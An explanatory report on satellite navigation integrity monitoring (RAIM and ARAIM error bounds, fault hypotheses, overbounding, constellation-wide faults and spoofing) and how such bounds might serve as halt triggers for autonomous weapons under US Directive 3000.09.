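# Satellite navigation integrity monitoring as a template for weapon halt triggers

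## Satellite navigation, its failures and the idea of a halt trigger

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from measured distances to satellites. The result is nearly always right to within a few metres, but occasionally it is badly wrong, and the display looks the same in both cases. Integrity monitoring assesses whether the position can be trusted. Undetected errors of this kind are unacceptable in aviation, so since the 1980s engineers have developed a method in which the receiver computes a bound on its own error, compares it with the largest error allowed for the flight, and warns the crew within seconds if the bound exceeds that limit.

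Weapons that recognise and attack targets with little or no human help face a similar difficulty, because they act on a computed answer that is usually right but sometimes wrong. US policy already requires them to stop or consult a person when they cannot keep within certain constraints, but it sets no numerical limit on how much doubt should stop them. The navigation method sets such a limit for positions, so it is worth asking how much of the method could be applied to weapons.

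### Finding a position

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts its location and the time. The receiver subtracts the broadcast time from the arrival time and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. The sphere around a second satellite intersects the first in a circle, and a third sphere intersects that circle at two points, one of which is usually far out in space.

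Three satellites would do if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver clock that is a thousandth of a second off puts every distance wrong by 300 kilometres. Fortunately the same clock error enters every distance taken at the same moment, which makes it just one more unknown to solve for. For a satellite *i* at known coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance ρᵢ is

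ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b + εᵢ

where x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, b is its clock offset, c is the speed of light and εᵢ is whatever error remains. Four unknowns need four equations, hence at least four satellites. With exactly four, though, the receiver can nearly always find a position and clock offset that fit the measurements perfectly, even when one of the measurements is nonsense. Only a fifth satellite gives it anything to check against.

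Most of the time εᵢ is nominal error, which comes from small mistakes in the predicted orbit and satellite clock, delay in the upper atmosphere, reflections off buildings and noise in the receiver. These errors usually add up to metres, and engineers can use long records to describe them with a known distribution, or at least to bound one. A fault is a departure from nominal error, and engineers can infer very little about its size from records of fault-free operation.

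The atomic clock aboard the GPS satellite SVN 23 failed in this way on 1 January 2004. By the usual account, the satellite went on broadcasting for nearly three hours after the clock began to drift, before ground controllers marked it unusable. During that time the broadcast included no warning that would have made receivers exclude the signal. A satellite clock error of ten microseconds changes the measured distance to that satellite by three kilometres. Solving for b does not remove the error, because it affects only one of the distances, and the computed position is therefore wrong.

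### Accurate, and still not safe to use

Four words describe how well a navigation system performs, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech. A hypothetical receiver illustrates the differences. In 999 out of 1,000 landings, the position it shows is within five metres of the true one. In the remaining landing, the position is two kilometres off, and the receiver displays it without any warning.

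Accuracy concerns typical errors. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in a satellite navigation encyclopedia that the European Space Agency hosts, notes that civil aviation tends to state accuracy at the 95 per cent level, meaning that 95 per cent of errors must lie below a given figure. The invented receiver passes easily because its one terrible landing falls in the 5 per cent that the measure excludes, and its score would be no worse if the miss were 200 kilometres.

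Integrity is the trust that a user can place in the output, including the system's ability to warn in time when the user should stop relying on it. Navipedia puts integrity requirements between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent, or between one exception in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. A receiver that fails without warning once in a thousand landings therefore fails a hundred times too often for the loosest requirement and a million times too often for the strictest. Pullen and Joerger, in *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, similarly use accuracy to describe errors within confidence intervals of 50 to 95 per cent, while integrity needs error bounds that apply at very low probabilities.

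Continuity is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation lasts to its end. The silent receiver appears to have perfect continuity because it never interrupts anyone. Availability is the share of time in which the system may be used, meaning that its bound on its own error is within the operation's limit. The silent receiver computes no bound, so its availability is zero for any operation that requires integrity, even though its screen is always lit.

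A receiver monitor set to raise an alarm at the slightest oddity might prevent one bad landing and break off fifty good ones, improving integrity at the expense of continuity. At the extreme, a receiver that raised the alarm all the time would never mislead a pilot, but it would be useless for navigation. A less sensitive setting restores continuity but lets some bad positions through. Pullen and Joerger treat this as a trade-off between integrity on one side and continuity and availability on the other. No choice of threshold removes the trade-off, though better measurements ease it.

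### What the receiver compares

The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can safely tolerate. It depends on the operation rather than the receiver, so an aircraft crossing an ocean has a much higher limit than one about to land. The true error is unknown in flight, so the receiver computes a protection level in real time. This is a bound that the true error has only a small allowed probability of exceeding without warning. The receiver then compares the protection level with the alert limit.

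Suppose the alert limit is 50 metres and the protection level is 30 metres. If the true error is 10 metres, the bound holds and the aircraft is safe. If the error is 40 metres, the bound has failed but the aircraft is still safe, which Navipedia calls misleading information. If the error is 70 metres and no timely warning comes, the pilot has hazardously misleading information, the event that integrity monitoring is meant to prevent. The probability of that event, stated per operation or per hour, is the integrity risk. According to Navipedia, the civil aviation standards do not explicitly define integrity risk, and some versions of the definition include the time allowed for a warning while others leave it out.

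Suppose instead that the protection level rises to 60 metres, perhaps because a satellite has set behind a ridge. The system is now unavailable for this operation, even if the true error is two metres. Stopping is wasteful in that single case. The receiver stops because it can no longer bound its position error tightly enough for the operation, without waiting for evidence that the position is wrong. This is probably the method's most attractive feature for a weapon, since evidence of a mistaken attack tends to arrive after the attack.

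Engineers can also check afterwards whether the bounds held. They plot each true error against its protection level, in a chart called a Stanford diagram, and look for points where the error was larger. This requires an independent record of the receiver's true position, which a survey or a more accurate instrument can supply. It is harder to get an equally reliable record of what a destroyed vehicle actually was.

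Time-to-alert is the longest time allowed between the error becoming unsafe and the user being warned. An aircraft on approach needs the warning within seconds, and the response to SVN 23 was far too slow for that. A faster control room would have helped only partly, because a warning from the ground still has to reach the aircraft.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, lets a receiver check its own measurements. It took shape in three papers from 1988. Bradford Parkinson and Penina Axelrad tested the mismatch between the measured distances and the receiver's best position estimate. R. Grover Brown and Paul McBurney compared the positions calculated by leaving out one satellite at a time. Mark Sturza applied a formal statistical test to the surplus measurements. All three methods rely on redundancy. If five or more distances do not agree on one position, at least one of them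 is wrong. Navipedia describes a common practice of basing integrity on a mechanism fully independent of the components it monitors. RAIM is only partly independent, because the same receiver makes all the measurements, although the satellites carry separate clocks.

### From an alert to a halt

A pilot who gets an integrity alert on approach can climb away and land by other means. A weapon with no person at the controls has to respond to the alert automatically. A halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that makes a weapon stop an engagement or get a person's approval before continuing. The simplest triggers use a clock or a map, for example to stop an engagement after twenty minutes or if the weapon leaves a particular valley.

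US policy has included something close to this for some years. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department reissued it in January 2023. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

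The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, as its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing." The directive separately calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That ability deals with unintended behaviour that has already begun, whereas the halting clause should take effect earlier, when the weapon can no longer do what its commander intended.

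It is fairly clear how a weapon could check two of the constraints, since time needs a clock and area needs a position. Navigation integrity applies directly to the area constraint, because a protection level of 200 metres is too large to confirm that a weapon is inside a boundary 150 metres away. The "other" constraints are open-ended. The target's identity presumably falls under the commander's intentions, but the clause does not mention recognition, and "sufficient confidence" is not a probability. The Department of Defense does make its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, so that office could provide numbers.

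The choice between terminating and asking also depends on a radio link, because a weapon out of contact with its operator can only terminate. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The wording of the clause may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's secondary title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Public reporting doesn't confirm whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

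The memorandum does not mention the halting clause, but it requires AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that stops or consults its operator fits that definition well. However, the White House also wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and a hurried drafter could count the clause as one. The memorandum also says that no company or adversary may have the capability to disable a system on which American forces depend. A halt trigger that the department specifies for itself seems compatible with this provision, but one that an enemy could set off at will, with a decoy or a jammer, would be hard to reconcile with it.

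Public argument over the revision has mostly concerned definitions. CSIS wants "autonomous weapon system" to cover software that assigns targets and directs other weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published before the 90 days were up, favours tightening the existing categories and notes that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal or agreed definition. Neither discusses the halting clause. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House Armed Services Committee, also on 5 June, approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive, while a more specific Senate draft had uncertain prospects. The House version would extend the directive to mission planning, according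 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

An example from Just Security shows a case where checking time and position is not enough. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up to seek cover. The swarm may still be within its permitted area and time, and it may know its own position to a few metres, but it is uncertain whether the vehicle in front of the camera is one of the tanks the commander meant, or a tank at all.

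That is a matter of target recognition, which means deciding from sensor data what an object is and whether it belongs to a class that may be attacked. CSIS describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. A position error can be measured in metres, and a receiver with enough satellites can use its surplus distance measurements to catch it. Mistaking a bus for a missile launcher is not an error of distance, and it is far from obvious what could provide the check that a fifth satellite provides in navigation. Which parts of the navigation method still work when the doubt is about what an object is rather than where the system is?

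## How a receiver tests its own position and bounds the error

RAIM first checks whether the receiver's distance measurements agree with one another. It then calculates the protection level, which is how far off the position could still be even if that check finds nothing wrong.

### Two readings that disagree

A Stanford textbook chapter, *Advanced RAIM*, introduces the check with an example in which two instruments measure an unknown number x, such as a position along a line. When an instrument is working properly, its error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The first instrument reads 0 and the second reads 10, so the best estimate is their average, 5.

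Nothing about the estimate itself looks suspicious. Averaging two readings divides the standard deviation by √2, and a careless receiver would report 5, give or take 0.7. The sign of trouble is the difference between the readings, which the chapter scales so that its standard deviation is also 1:

t = (y₂ − y₁)/√2 = (ε₂ − ε₁)/√2

The true x cancels out, so the statistic t depends only on the two errors, and a receiver can calculate it without knowing where it is. Here t is about 7.07. Ordinary noise would produce a value that far from zero less than twice in a trillion attempts, so at least one of the readings is almost certainly faulty.

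The designer has to choose how large t must be before the receiver raises an alert. With a threshold of 3, ordinary noise causes a false alert about once in 370 tests. A threshold of 5 cuts that to about once in 1.7 million, but a fault then has to be larger for the receiver to detect it. No threshold will show which instrument is wrong, since readings of 0 and 10 are equally plausible. The test also can't detect equal errors in both readings, because they cancel out of t just as x does.

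### From one number to a position

A satellite receiver has to solve for four unknowns at once, and its distance equations contain square roots. It therefore begins with a rough position, works out the distances it would expect to measure there, and keeps only the differences between measured and expected distances. Close to the rough position, those differences are very nearly proportional to the correction that the position needs. This gives a linear model:

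y = Gx + ε

Here y is the list of differences, x holds the four corrections and ε holds the measurement errors. Each row of the geometry matrix G describes the direction to one satellite, with an extra 1 for the clock. The receiver solves for x by weighted least squares:

x̂ = Sy, with S = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

The matrix W contains the weights, normally one divided by the square of each measurement's standard deviation, so that a noisy satellite counts for less.

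The residuals, r = y − Gx̂, are the differences between the measurements and the values calculated from the fitted position. The receiver divides each residual by its measurement's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If all the errors are nominal, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with N − 4 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of satellites. With eight satellites, the sum then averages 4 and exceeds 28.5 once in 100,000 cases, so a receiver allowed one false alert in 100,000 tests would set its threshold at 28.5. In the two-instrument example, the residuals are −5 and +5 and the sum is 50, which is the square of 7.07, so the two tests are equivalent.

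Only part of a fault shows up in the residuals. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) explains why in its review of the navigation theory, which it then adapts to cameras. The part of a fault that is inconsistent with any position remains in the residuals, where the test can detect it. The rest looks exactly like a change in position or clock offset, so the fit absorbs it, and this part alone causes the position error. Small residuals are therefore weak evidence of a good position unless engineers also make assumptions about which faults can occur.

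### Leaving out one satellite at a time

The comparison that Brown and McBurney proposed in 1988 works on positions instead of residuals. ARAIM's reference method is of the same kind, and engineers call it solution separation. The receiver computes its position from all the satellites, x̂, and then again without satellite k, x̂₋ₖ. If satellite k is faulty, x̂ moves with the fault and x̂₋ₖ does not. The gap between them, dₖ = x̂ − x̂₋ₖ, therefore grows with the position error that the fault causes. The receiver makes this comparison for every satellite and raises an alert if any gap exceeds its threshold:

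Tₖ = σ(dₖ) · Q⁻¹(α/2K)

In this formula, σ(dₖ) is the standard deviation of the gap under nominal errors, α is the allowed probability of a false alert, and K is the number of gaps. Q(u) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds u, and its inverse, Q⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Dividing α by 2K splits the allowed probability equally among K tests, each of which can raise an alert in either direction.

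According to the Stanford chapter, this test gives the lowest possible integrity risk for a given false-alert rate when there is a single fault and the position comes from least squares. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, the 2012 reference version of ARAIM by Blanch, Walter and colleagues, still includes the chi-square test as a sanity check. If the squared residuals are too large but none of the gaps is, the measurements are wrong in some way that the designers did not list. The receiver must then treat its protection level as invalid, and it may not repair the position by dropping a satellite. A weapon's halt trigger could well use a similar rule, since it covers failures that nobody thought to describe.

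A receiver needs one more satellite to identify and remove a faulty one, a step called exclusion, than to detect that a fault exists. *Land mobile satellite channel model for autonomous GPS positioning estimation* (2019) gives the usual minimums as five satellites for detection and six for exclusion. With five, leaving out any one satellite leaves four, which fit some position perfectly even if one of them is faulty. The receiver then has five candidate positions and no grounds for choosing between them. With six, leaving out the faulty satellite leaves five that agree, while leaving out any other keeps the faulty one in the group, which will usually disagree.

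These minimums assume that the satellites are well spread across the sky and belong to one constellation. GPS and Galileo use separate clock references, so a receiver that combines them must solve for a fifth unknown, and both minimums rise by one.

Exclusion lets a flight continue after a fault, but it uses up some of the allowed integrity risk. A receiver that can choose among several repaired positions has several chances to choose a bad one, so the Stanford chapter requires it to divide the allowed risk among all the options. The reference algorithm keeps an excluded satellite out of the position for at least ten minutes.

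### The integrity requirement

Bruvik and colleagues point out that if any fault were possible, the protection level would be infinite, because some combination of errors could shift the position by any distance and leave no residual. Engineers therefore list specific fault hypotheses. Under H₀ every measurement is nominal, under H₁ only satellite 1 is faulty, and so on. Exactly one hypothesis is true at any moment, so two satellites failing together need a separate hypothesis. Engineers assign each hypothesis a fault prior pₖ beforehand, based on satellite records and the operators' commitments, and the priors add up to 1.

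The list of fault hypotheses can be long. Blanch and colleagues consider 20 satellites in view, each with a prior fault probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach, which gives 20 hypotheses with one faulty satellite and 190 with two. The probability of three or more faults is about 1.3 in a billion, small enough for the receiver to subtract from its allowed risk and otherwise ignore.

The hypotheses specify which satellites are faulty but put no limit on the size of the fault. According to the Stanford chapter, a probability distribution for fault sizes would have to be so wide that the resulting bounds would be useless.

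With AL for the alert limit and R for the allowed integrity risk, the requirement is

Σₖ pₖ · P(|x̂ − x| > AL and no alert | Hₖ) ≤ R

The sum includes every hypothesis, even the fault-free one. Each term is the probability that a hypothesis is true multiplied by the probability that, under that hypothesis, the position is unsafe and the receiver gives no alert. For LPV-200, a type of landing approach with vertical guidance down to 200 feet, the chapter gives alert limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, with a time-to-alert of six seconds. The allowed risk is 2 in 10 million per approach. The formula leaves out the time-to-alert and applies the requirement at a single instant.

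### Deriving the protection level

To get the protection level, the receiver replaces AL in the requirement with an unknown distance PL and finds the smallest PL that satisfies it. For the fault-free term, if the full position has a nominal standard deviation σ₀ in the coordinate of interest, its error exceeds PL in either direction with probability 2·Q(PL/σ₀).

The receiver can bound the terms with a fault without knowing the fault's size. Suppose that satellite k is faulty and the receiver has raised no alert. The full position and the position computed without satellite k then differ by at most Tₖ. If the full position is wrong by more than PL, the position without satellite k must therefore be wrong by more than PL − Tₖ. That second position does not use satellite k, so its error is nominal, with a known standard deviation σₖ, however large the fault is.

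Adding up the terms gives the equation that the Stanford chapter singles out as perhaps its most important:

2·Q(PL/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ · Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = R

This sum covers only the hypotheses with a fault. Its terms don't also need a factor of 2, because the chapter uses a sharper inequality. A simpler argument would include the factor because the position could be wrong in either direction.

The protection level depends on where the satellites are, how noisy they are, how often they fail and how much risk the operation allows. The receiver uses its actual measurements only for the test, not in this equation, so an airline can predict the protection level before take-off. If the test fails, the chapter in effect sets the protection level to infinity, which exceeds any alert limit. A receiver can also calculate a protection level without the alert limit, so the same receiver can serve any operation.

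### A worked example with five measurements

Suppose five instruments each measure the same unknown with standard deviation s. The total allowed false-alert probability is 1 in 100,000, and the allowed integrity risk is 1 in 10 million. Each measurement has a prior fault probability of 1 in 100,000. For simplicity, the designer allocates half the integrity risk to the fault-free case and divides the other half equally among the five single faults, which gives each fault 1 in 100 million.

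| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average of five | s/√5 | 0.447 s |
| Standard deviation of the average of four | s/√4 | 0.500 s |
| Standard deviation of the gap between them | √(0.25 − 0.20) · s | 0.224 s |
| Alert threshold for the gap | Q⁻¹(10⁻⁵/10) × 0.224 s = 4.75 × 0.224 s | 1.06 s |
| Bound for the fault-free case | Q⁻¹(2.5 × 10⁻⁸) × 0.447 s = 5.45 × 0.447 s | 2.44 s |
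| Bound for each single fault | 1.06 s + Q⁻¹(10⁻⁸/10⁻⁵) × 0.500 s = 1.06 s + 3.09 × 0.500 s | 2.61 s |

The protection level has to cover every case, so it is the larger of the two bounds, 2.61 s, or 7.8 metres for a standard deviation of 3 metres. The half-and-half split is slightly wasteful because the fault-free case does not use all of its share. Solving the full equation without a fixed split gives 2.53 s, or 7.6 metres. The example ignores double faults. The ten possible pairs, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, would together use 1 per cent of the allowed risk.

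Because faults are already rare, the receiver needs the remaining four measurements in the single-fault line to be good only 999 times in 1,000, so the multiplier is 3.09 rather than 5 or more. If faults were ten times as common, the multiplier would rise to 3.72 and the protection level to 2.92 s. A tenfold mistake in the fault prior therefore changes the bound by about 12 per cent. The change is this small only because the tails of a normal distribution fall away so quickly.

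The receiver could also be misled at any point during an approach, not just at a single instant. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022) revised the reference algorithm to allow for this in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*. They assume an LPV approach lasts 150 seconds and divide that by the six-second time-to-alert. This gives at most 25 separate occasions for a misleading position, so they multiply the instantaneous risk by up to 25. In the example, with the alert threshold unchanged, this would raise the protection level to about 3.04 s, or 9.1 metres.

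### The worst fault that stays hidden

Medium-sized faults are the most dangerous, because the receiver will almost certainly detect a huge fault and a tiny one does little harm. In the example, an error of 5.3 s in one measurement (16 metres if s is 3 metres) shifts the average of five by 1.06 s, exactly to the alert threshold. Noise can then push the gap to either side of the threshold, so the receiver misses the fault about half the time.

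Older forms of RAIM describe the same danger with a slope. As an error in one measurement grows, the position error and the residuals grow in proportion to each other. On a graph with residual size along the bottom and position error up the side, each satellite has its own straight line from the origin. The alert threshold is a vertical line, and a fault remains hidden as long as it lies to the left of it. A satellite with a steep line can cause a large position error before its fault reaches the threshold. For measurement k, the slope is

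slopeₖ = |Sₖ| · sₖ / √(1 − hₖ)

where Sₖ is the weight of the measurement in the coordinate of interest and sₖ is its standard deviation. The number hₖ, between 0 and 1, describes how closely the fit follows that measurement. If a satellite is alone in its part of the sky, hₖ is near 1. The fitted position then bends to match the satellite, so its fault leaves little residual and the slope is steep. With only four satellites, every hₖ equals 1 and every slope is infinite.

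In the five-measurement example, every slope is 0.224 s. The chi-square test again has four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 28.5, whose square root is 5.34. It allows a hidden shift of 5.34 × 0.224 s, or 1.19 s, compared with 1.06 s for solution separation. With real satellite positions the slopes differ, and the steepest one normally sets the bound. Without a usable distribution of fault sizes to average over, engineers have to assume that whichever satellite fails will fail by the most damaging amount.

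Replacing one of the five instruments with a better one can therefore raise the protection level. If the new instrument has a third of the noise of each of the others, least squares gives it nine times the weight of each, and the standard deviation of the result falls from 0.45 s to 0.28 s. But the protection level rises from 2.61 s to 3.52 s, because the result now depends mostly on one instrument and the other four are too noisy to check it closely. A plain average of the same five readings has a higher standard deviation, 0.41 s, but a protection level of only 2.40 s. The Stanford chapter notes that least squares does not necessarily give ARAIM its best performance, and this is one way it can fall short. The same arithmetic applies to any system that relies on one excellent sensor and several mediocre ones.

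### Three numbers that resemble a protection level

A confidence interval usually describes ordinary noise. For the five equal instruments, an interval that leaves out only 1 nominal error in 10 million extends 2.38 s either side of the estimate, close to the protection level of 2.61 s. After one instrument is upgraded, the interval shrinks to 1.48 s while the protection level grows to 3.52 s. Unlike the interval, the protection level allows for the possibility that the better instrument is not working. Bruvik and colleagues draw the same distinction when they describe protection levels as bounds derived from a fault model, a detection threshold and an allocation of integrity risk. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) defines them more simply, as the largest errors that the fault detection is not expected to catch.

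Circular error probable (CEP) is a common measure of the accuracy of bombs and missiles. It is the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half of the impacts. If the misses follow a normal distribution that is equally wide in all directions, only 1 in 10 million falls more than 4.8 times the CEP from the aim point, so a weapon with a CEP of 5 metres would almost never miss by more than 24 metres. But the misses of a weapon with a faulty sensor do not follow that distribution. CEP also comes from earlier test shots, so it is the same whether the weapon has ten satellites in view or four, while a protection level changes with current conditions.

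A classifier's confidence score is even further from an integrity bound. An image classifier typically gives each class it was trained on a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 images that score 0.99 for "tank" do show tanks, at least among images like those in the test set. Because this is an average over many images, it is closer to a measure of accuracy than of integrity. The score comes with no list of possible faults, no separate test for them, and no margin for a fault that a test would miss. The scores still add up to 1 when the object belongs to a class the classifier was not trained on.

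### Overbounding

All the multipliers in the worked example come from the normal distribution, but real satellite errors do not quite follow it. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackknife ARAIM* that errors in satellite orbits and clocks have heavy tails, so large errors occur more often than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation predicts. The fault-free bound of 5.45 standard deviations relies on a tail probability of 1 in 40 million, and that far from the centre even a slightly heavy tail makes a large difference to that probability.

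Engineers respond by overbounding, or replacing the unknown error distribution with a more pessimistic one that is easy to calculate with. They usually choose a normal distribution wide enough that it does not understate the probability of exceeding any error size that matters. If the real errors are symmetrical and have a single peak, pessimistic distributions for the individual satellites also give a pessimistic distribution for the position. If a satellite may also have a small constant error, or bias, ARAIM adds an upper limit on it.

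An example with invented numbers shows how much a small share of larger errors can widen the bound. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the other comes from a normal distribution three times as wide. The standard deviation of the whole mixture is 1.04 metres, but a normal distribution that covers its tails down to 1 in 10 million needs a standard deviation of about 2.5 metres. The receiver therefore has to treat its measurements as more than twice as noisy as they are.

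ARAIM therefore uses two error models for each satellite. It uses the pessimistic one in the terms that protect integrity and the realistic one in the alert thresholds, where an exaggerated standard deviation would make the test less sensitive. GPS makes a similar distinction in its broadcasts. *Civil Integrity Support Message (ISM) Formats* (Anthony, 2026), a draft revision of one of the system's interface documents, separates a nominal accuracy figure from an upper-bound figure and ties the integrity properties to 4.42 or 5.73 times the upper bound. For a normal distribution, about 1 error in 100,000 would fall outside the first multiple and 1 in 100 million outside the second.

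Overly pessimistic error bounds make the system unavailable. Yan and colleagues simulated receivers around the world, with nominal errors modelled on real data. With GPS alone, the usual Gaussian overbounds gave a vertical protection level of 50 metres at the 99.5th percentile. Adding Galileo raised it above 60 metres despite the additional satellites, because Galileo's errors had heavier tails and needed wider overbounds. With the same satellites but bounds that followed the real shape of the errors more closely, the combined system's protection level stayed below 40 metres. Using these bounds and an alert limit of 35 metres, the system operated normally more than 92 per cent of the time.

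### How far ARAIM has come by 2026

Aircraft have used ordinary RAIM with GPS since the mid-1990s. Blanch and colleagues say it guarantees horizontal error bounds of one nautical mile worldwide, or 0.3 nautical miles with somewhat lower availability. It normally assumes that no more than one satellite is faulty, and it gives no vertical guidance. In *Advanced RAIM*, a presentation for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Berz (2026) describes ordinary RAIM as an essential part of most air transport operations.

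ARAIM has international standards but is still at an early stage of deployment. In April 2025, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, announced that its council had adopted technical specifications for ARAIM, which became applicable on 27 November of that year. Berz expects a first horizontal service around 2026 and a vertical one around 2030. The horizontal service can begin with default values for fault rates and nominal errors, based on the satellite operators' commitments in the standards. Later, the satellites are to broadcast an integrity support message with updated values, which ground analysts would revise monthly.

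The equipment is behind those dates. RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, schedules the receiver standard with horizontal ARAIM for June 2027 in its *Terms of Reference Special Committee SC-159* (2026), and mentions vertical ARAIM only as a candidate for a later revision. In Anthony's March 2026 draft, the format of the GPS integrity message was still being completed in time for that receiver standard. De Simoni and Simon, in *Galileo* (2026), do not include ARAIM among the European system's current services and expect an initial service in about five years. EUROCONTROL has already tested the horizontal algorithm on recorded flights, in *Evaluation of H-ARAIM Reference Algorithm Performance Using Flight Data* (2025).

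Vertical guidance also needs a second GPS frequency, L5, to remove the delay caused by the upper atmosphere. But a notice from NAVCEN, the US Coast Guard's navigation centre, describes L5 as pre-operational and warns against using it where lives depend on it. RNT Foundation's *OCX Cancelled* (2026) reports that in April the US Space Force cancelled OCX, the long-delayed replacement for the ground system that controls GPS satellites, leaving the service to improve the existing system and look for alternatives.

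## Errors that agree with one another

RAIM can detect a fault only if the fault makes the measurements disagree. Suppose that in the five-instrument example every reading is too high by 10 s, ten times its standard deviation. The average is also too high by 10 s, but the differences between the readings are unchanged, so the receiver raises no alert and reports a protection level of 2.61 s.

Satellite measurements have the same weakness. Let δ be a false shift in the receiver's position and clock offset, and suppose the errors in the measured distances happen to equal Gδ. The linear model then becomes

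y = Gx + Gδ + ε = G(x + δ) + ε

A receiver at x + δ would make exactly these measurements. The fit therefore gives x + δ to within nominal error, and the residuals contain only nominal error. Lowering the threshold does not help. Leaving out satellites one at a time does not help either, because every subset gives the same wrong position.

With eight satellites in view, coordinated errors in only five are enough to move the position without leaving a residual. The three healthy distances cannot fix four unknowns, so some combined change of position and clock offset always leaves those distances unchanged. Exclusion can also remove a correct reading. If four of the five instruments read 10 s too high and the fifth is right, the readings disagree and the receiver detects a fault. The four wrong readings agree with one another, so the receiver discards the correct one and continues with an error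 of 10 s and a protection level of about 3.1 s.

Redundant measurements help only to the extent that their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

### When a whole constellation is wrong

Satellite operators can accidentally produce consistent errors. The Stanford chapter *Advanced RAIM* calls a fault narrow if it affects satellites independently, as a failing clock does, and wide if it can affect several satellites of one constellation at once. Satellites in a constellation have separate clocks but share a ground segment that calculates their orbits and clock corrections, so a mistake there can affect all of them.

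The chapter mentions two wide faults in the Russian constellation GLONASS. In one, the operators adjusted the clock reference in stages, which left some satellites on one reference and the rest on another. A receiver with enough satellites from both groups would probably detect that split. An error in the Earth orientation parameters, which describe how the Earth is turned at a given moment, is another likely cause of wide faults and is harder to detect. All the satellites depend on the same parameters, so a wrong rotation angle would swing every calculated orbit around the Earth's axis together, and the receiver's position with them, leaving no residual. At the equator, an error equivalent to a tenth of a second of rotation would move the position by about 46 metres, which is more than the 40-metre horizontal alert limit for LPV-200.

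ARAIM deals with this by adding a hypothesis for each constellation, under which its satellites may have any combination of errors. To test each hypothesis, the receiver computes a position from the other constellation alone and compares it with the position from both. It calculates the threshold and protection level as it does for a single-satellite fault.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose GPS alone and Galileo alone would each give the aircraft's height with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and together with one of 1.06 metres. The false-alert and integrity allowances are the same as in the five-instrument example, and each constellation has a 1 in 10,000 prior probability of a wide fault. Covering a wide fault raises the bound from the fault-free 5.8 metres to 10.1 metres. If the two constellations disagree while each is consistent within itself, comparing them cannot show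 which is wrong.

ARAIM does not protect against wide faults in both constellations at once, a combination engineers consider unlikely enough to neglect. Multiplying the example's priors gives a probability of 1 in 100 million, but this is valid only if the two ground segments fail independently. Independence seems a reasonable assumption for accidents, since different organisations run GPS and Galileo.

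### Deliberately false signals

Spoofing means broadcasting imitation satellite signals so that receivers calculate a false position or time. Jamming drowns the real signals in noise. A jammed receiver usually cannot calculate a position, so the service becomes unavailable. This is inconvenient, but integrity monitoring is also supposed to make the service unavailable when there is doubt. Spoofing, by contrast, can leave the receiver with a full set of signals that agree with one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that spoofing can produce "hazardously misleading" position information, according to the extract in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

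*Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, says that RAIM can detect false signals when there are only one or a few and the great majority are real, because the measurements conflict. If all the signals are false, they can deliver consistent information, and RAIM cannot detect them. The guide adds that RAIM was not designed to protect against spoofing. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a page from an aircraft equipment manual, says that when false signals capture a receiver only partly, the effects look much like jamming, but full capture without detection can give misleading guidance for as long as the signals last.

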